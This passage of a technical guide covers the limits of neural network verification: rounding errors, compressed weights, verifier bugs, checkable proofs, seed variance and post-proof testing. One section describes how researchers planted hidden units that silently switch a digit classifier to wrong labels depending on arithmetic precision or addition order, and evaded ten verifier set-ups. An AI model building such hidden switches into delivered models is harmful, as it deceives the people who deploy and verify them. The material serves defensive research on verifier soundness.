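In most networks these differences are tiny and matter only when the margin is close to zero. They still caused problems in the verification competition, where earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove a property while another refuted it, and both could be right under the rules. In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within its limits, then ran the network on it with a fixed version of a standard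 program. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool kept its points, but the organisers didn't treat the result as evidence against another tool's proof.

An engineer can allow for small rounding errors by proving a stronger property. Suppose rounding changes each score by at most 0.0001. The margin between two scores can then change by at most 0.0002, so a proof that the real-number margin is always above 0.001 also guarantees a positive margin in the deployed network. The 0.0001 limit is difficult to establish, because comparing outputs on a sample of inputs doesn't guarantee that the error stays within that limit on other inputs.

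Rounding can also break an assumption about a function's shape. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), never decreases as x rises. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show that the 32-bit version sometimes decreases. It returns 0.9375 at x = 15 but 0.93749994 at about x = 15.000003. A proof that relies on SoftSign never decreasing would therefore be incorrect for the program, even though it is correct for the formula.

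#### Exploiting the difference

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that an attacker can make the difference as large as they like. They gave a handwritten-digit classifier an extra unit that computes a sum like the one above. The result depends on whether the network is running in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, and further units use it to switch the classifier to wrong labels in 32-bit arithmetic. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit.

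Szász and colleagues tried ten verifier set-ups, including several versions of CROWN, on networks of this kind. None detected a switch that depended on precision. In other networks, the switch depended on the order of addition. One of these, run in PyTorch on a graphics card, was right on 0.11% of images when it processed them one at a time and on 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten. All ten set-ups detected the switch in that network, but none detected it in another network where a rarer order triggered it.

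This is evidence about what a dishonest supplier could do. It doesn't show how often rounding changes the answers of an ordinarily trained network, where there is no reason to expect such a unit.

Szász and colleagues identify a case in which existing methods work, though they don't offer a verifier that solves the problem. If the deployed system always performs the same operations in the same order, a verifier that follows that order with the same precision and rounding gives valid bounds. If the order can vary, the verifier has to cover the order that gives the lowest result, and they suspect that finding it is NP-hard. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, in which the rounding error has a known limit, as a promising alternative.

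A tool's description may not make clear which guarantee it gives. Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT's developers say it maintains "floating-point soundness". This phrase can mean that rounding inside the verifier doesn't invalidate its bounds on the real-number network, a weaker claim than covering every output of the deployed network. Szász and colleagues didn't test PyRAT.

#### Verifying the program itself

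Another remedy is to verify the network's program code, including its arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 C problems with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks. With 15 minutes of processor time per problem, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11% of cases on average, a wrong one in 3%, and an inconclusive result in the rest.

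Only 10 of the 225 wrong verdicts were false proofs, all from one tool, PeSCo. The others were false alarms, which waste time but don't make an unsafe program look safe. Size is a greater obstacle than these errors. The tools solved on average 42% of the problems about single layers, but at most 3% in the two groups of networks taken from the verification competition, even though those networks have only 64 to 512 neurons. For now, this remedy suits small components.

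#### Compressed networks and the draft ISO/IEC rule

Developers often reduce a network's precision so that it fits on a smaller chip, but a proof about the original network may not hold for the compressed one. The two-pixel classifier answers "car" when 2x₁ − x₂ is zero or more, and for the image (100, 150) the property holds up to a radius of 16. If a compressed version stores each weight as a multiple of 0.15, the weights 2 and −1 become 1.95 and −1.05. This version still labels the original image "car", with a score of 37.5. But for (84, 166), which is inside the proved set, the score falls from 2 to −10.5 and the label becomes "airplane". The developers should therefore run the verifier on the compressed weights.

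The ISO/IEC draft's clause on deployment says that evaluators "should" use statistical methods to check that a change of arithmetic or of the technology stack hasn't pushed the network past its thresholds. This check is only recommended, but anyone who carries it out must ("shall") consider the change of arithmetic in each operator and the reordering of numerical expressions, where these apply.

Testing easily catches some of these failures. An ordinary accuracy test in 32-bit arithmetic would expose the network that mislabels almost every image at that precision. But another network failed on single images and worked in batches of ten, so testers have to use the final hardware, library and batch size. A pass also applies only to that configuration. Szász and colleagues tried eight environments, and none activated the fault in the network with the rarer trigger. A later software update could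 therefore activate a fault that every test had missed.

### The verifier can be wrong

A verifier is a large program and can contain errors. In the competition, the organisers can usually recognise a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample to the same query. If no tool finds one, the false proof earns full points.

In 2023, Marabou reported proofs of every query on the vision-transformer benchmark, and no other tool had a counterexample. The organisers later found that the proofs were unsound because of problems with an external solver (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, *SoundnessBench*, 2024). ACT's unconfirmed proofs on the same benchmark in 2026 could also be unsound.

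#### Planted counterexamples

Zhou and colleagues built a test for verifiers by training networks that contain known counterexamples. They trained each network to mislabel chosen points by a small margin and to resist adversarial attacks everywhere else. They attacked each network with projected gradient descent, using 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, and with AutoAttack, and kept only the counterexamples that neither attack found. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks.

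Any proof for one of those 206 queries must be false. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT produced false proofs for networks with average pooling, a step that replaces each small block of values with its mean. The 2023 version of Marabou produced false proofs for a network with the tanh activation function and for vision transformers. On most of the other networks, none of the tools produced a false proof.

The pooling error came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to compute bounds. Its code was written for neighbouring blocks that neither overlap nor leave gaps, and it gave wrong bounds without a warning for other layouts. The developers have since fixed the error. An engineer who had checked α,β-CROWN's proofs with NeuralSAT would have found that the two tools agreed, so a useful second check has to come from a verifier that doesn't share such a component.

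The 2026 competition included a version of this benchmark with 60 queries. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of them, Vibecheck for 39 and PyRAT for 7. SuperSimple's gradient attack, which did well elsewhere in the competition, found none. Attacking a model after a proof can therefore expose a verifier's error, but it may well miss one. The other tools' results suggest that a strong second verifier is a better check.

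Wrong answers also cluster in particular benchmarks. In the 2026 results, which count wrong verdicts and missing counterexamples together, 86 of NeuralSAT's 94 wrong answers and 54 of the 58 from another tool, nnenum, came from the safeNLP text benchmark. A verifier may therefore be unreliable on a new type of network even if it has done well on others. Developers can test for this by using Zhou and colleagues' method to plant counterexamples in a small network of the type they plan to verify, then checking whether the verifier reports a proof.

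#### Proofs that another program can check

A few verifiers, including Marabou, can write out their proofs for a separate program to check. Users then have to trust only this proof checker, which should be much simpler than the verifier. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) says that directly verifying a mature verifier is close to infeasible, and describes the first certified proof checker for neural networks, meaning one that has itself been mathematically proved correct.

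Marabou's built-in proof checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), so rounding could affect the check as well as the proof. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a logic solver and writes the proofs in Alethe, a standard format that an independent checker can read. It produced valid proofs in the vast majority of cases.

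Checkable proofs take up a lot of memory, and to produce them the verifier has to switch off any optimisation that the proof format can't describe. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) presents a method that removes unused steps. It made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) instead uses two proofs, one showing that a simplified network has the property and the other that the simplified network covers everything the original can do.

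Developers can also verify part of a verifier. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) proves that the central engine of the verifier VeRAPAk always finishes and correctly divides the problem into pieces. VeRAPAk also lets users swap its methods for proving properties and finding counterexamples, and those methods can still contain errors.

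The competition's organisers hope eventually to require checkable proofs from all tools. Such a proof would cover only the network and requirement in the files, so it wouldn't reveal a badly chosen perturbation set or a change of arithmetic.

### A retrained model needs new proofs

Developers retrain models regularly, for example to add new data. Even with the same data and code, the resulting model depends on the seed, a number that determines the random choices in training. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much the seed affects verification. They trained ten small networks to classify handwritten digits and ten to recognise frost in pictures of Mars, changing only the seed within each group. They then ran α,β-CROWN on every network, using the same 100 test images within each group and a limit of five minutes per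 image.

| | Handwritten digits | Mars frost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of accuracy | 0.057 points | 0.198 points |
| Radius with the largest spread in proofs | 0.007 | 0.0009 |
| Average share of images proved | 54.3% | 39.1% |
| Standard deviation of that share | 28.9 points | 11.8 points |

For the digits, the gap between the best and worst seed was as large as 83 points. A developer who compared only these networks' accuracy would have considered them interchangeable.

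Part of the spread comes from the choice of radius. The average share of digits proved robust falls from 81.6% at a radius of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so small differences in the radius that networks can withstand produce large differences in the share proved at 0.007. Unfinished queries also count as failures, so some networks may have lower shares because they are harder to verify, even if they are no less robust.

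Le and Cao compare the spread with the improvements reported in 11 papers on certified robustness, which are at most 9.85 points, and conclude that those results are probably unconvincing. Their evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because they used ordinary training, while most of those papers study methods designed to make robustness provable, whose results may vary less. Their advice to report the uncertainty across seeds is still sound.

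Choosing the seed with the most proofs may not help much. Le and Cao split the 100 images in half and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was at least 0.97 for the digits, but for Mars frost it fell to 0.31 at one radius, where the average share proved was 62%. With 50 images in each half, chance alone can move that share by about 7 points, and the networks differed by only 6, so the low correlation may reflect the small test sets.

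A retrained network needs new proofs even if its design, data and accuracy are the same. Until the developers rerun the verifier, adversarial attacks can reveal whether the new network has become much less robust. Random noise tests are less useful for this. In the PRBench comparison, they barely distinguished the two classifiers that differed so much under attack.

### What to test after the proof

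First-phase tests normally run on the development version of a model. After the proof, evaluators should test the version to be deployed, on its own hardware and with its final settings. They can start with perturbations from the proved sets. At 0.003 seconds per run, trying 100 noise patterns on each of 620 proved images takes about three minutes.

If every assumption behind the proofs is correct, none of these runs can fail. A single failure is therefore more informative than in an ordinary noise test, where it might be within the tolerance. To find the cause, an evaluator can work through the following checks:

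1. Compare the deployed weights with the ones the verifier analysed.
2. Check that the failing input is inside the perturbation set after all rescaling and rounding.
3. Run the input through the original network in 64-bit arithmetic. If the answer is right there, the fault probably lies in the deployed arithmetic or software.
4. If the answer is wrong there too, the verifier has probably declared a false property proved, and its developers need the example.

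Random noise rarely comes close to a decision boundary, so evaluators should also test the inputs at which attacks or the verifier found the smallest margins. A small rounding difference is most likely to change the label on those inputs. Many devices return only an answer and no gradient, but evaluators can compute these inputs on the development version and replay them on the device.

Most of the remaining effort should go into testing newly labelled inputs and recorded disturbances outside the sets covered by the proofs, because the proofs don't rule out failures there. The ISO/IEC draft also provides for re-evaluation later in a system's life. Evaluators then have to repeat the original verification and validation, and document changes to both the network and its conditions of use.
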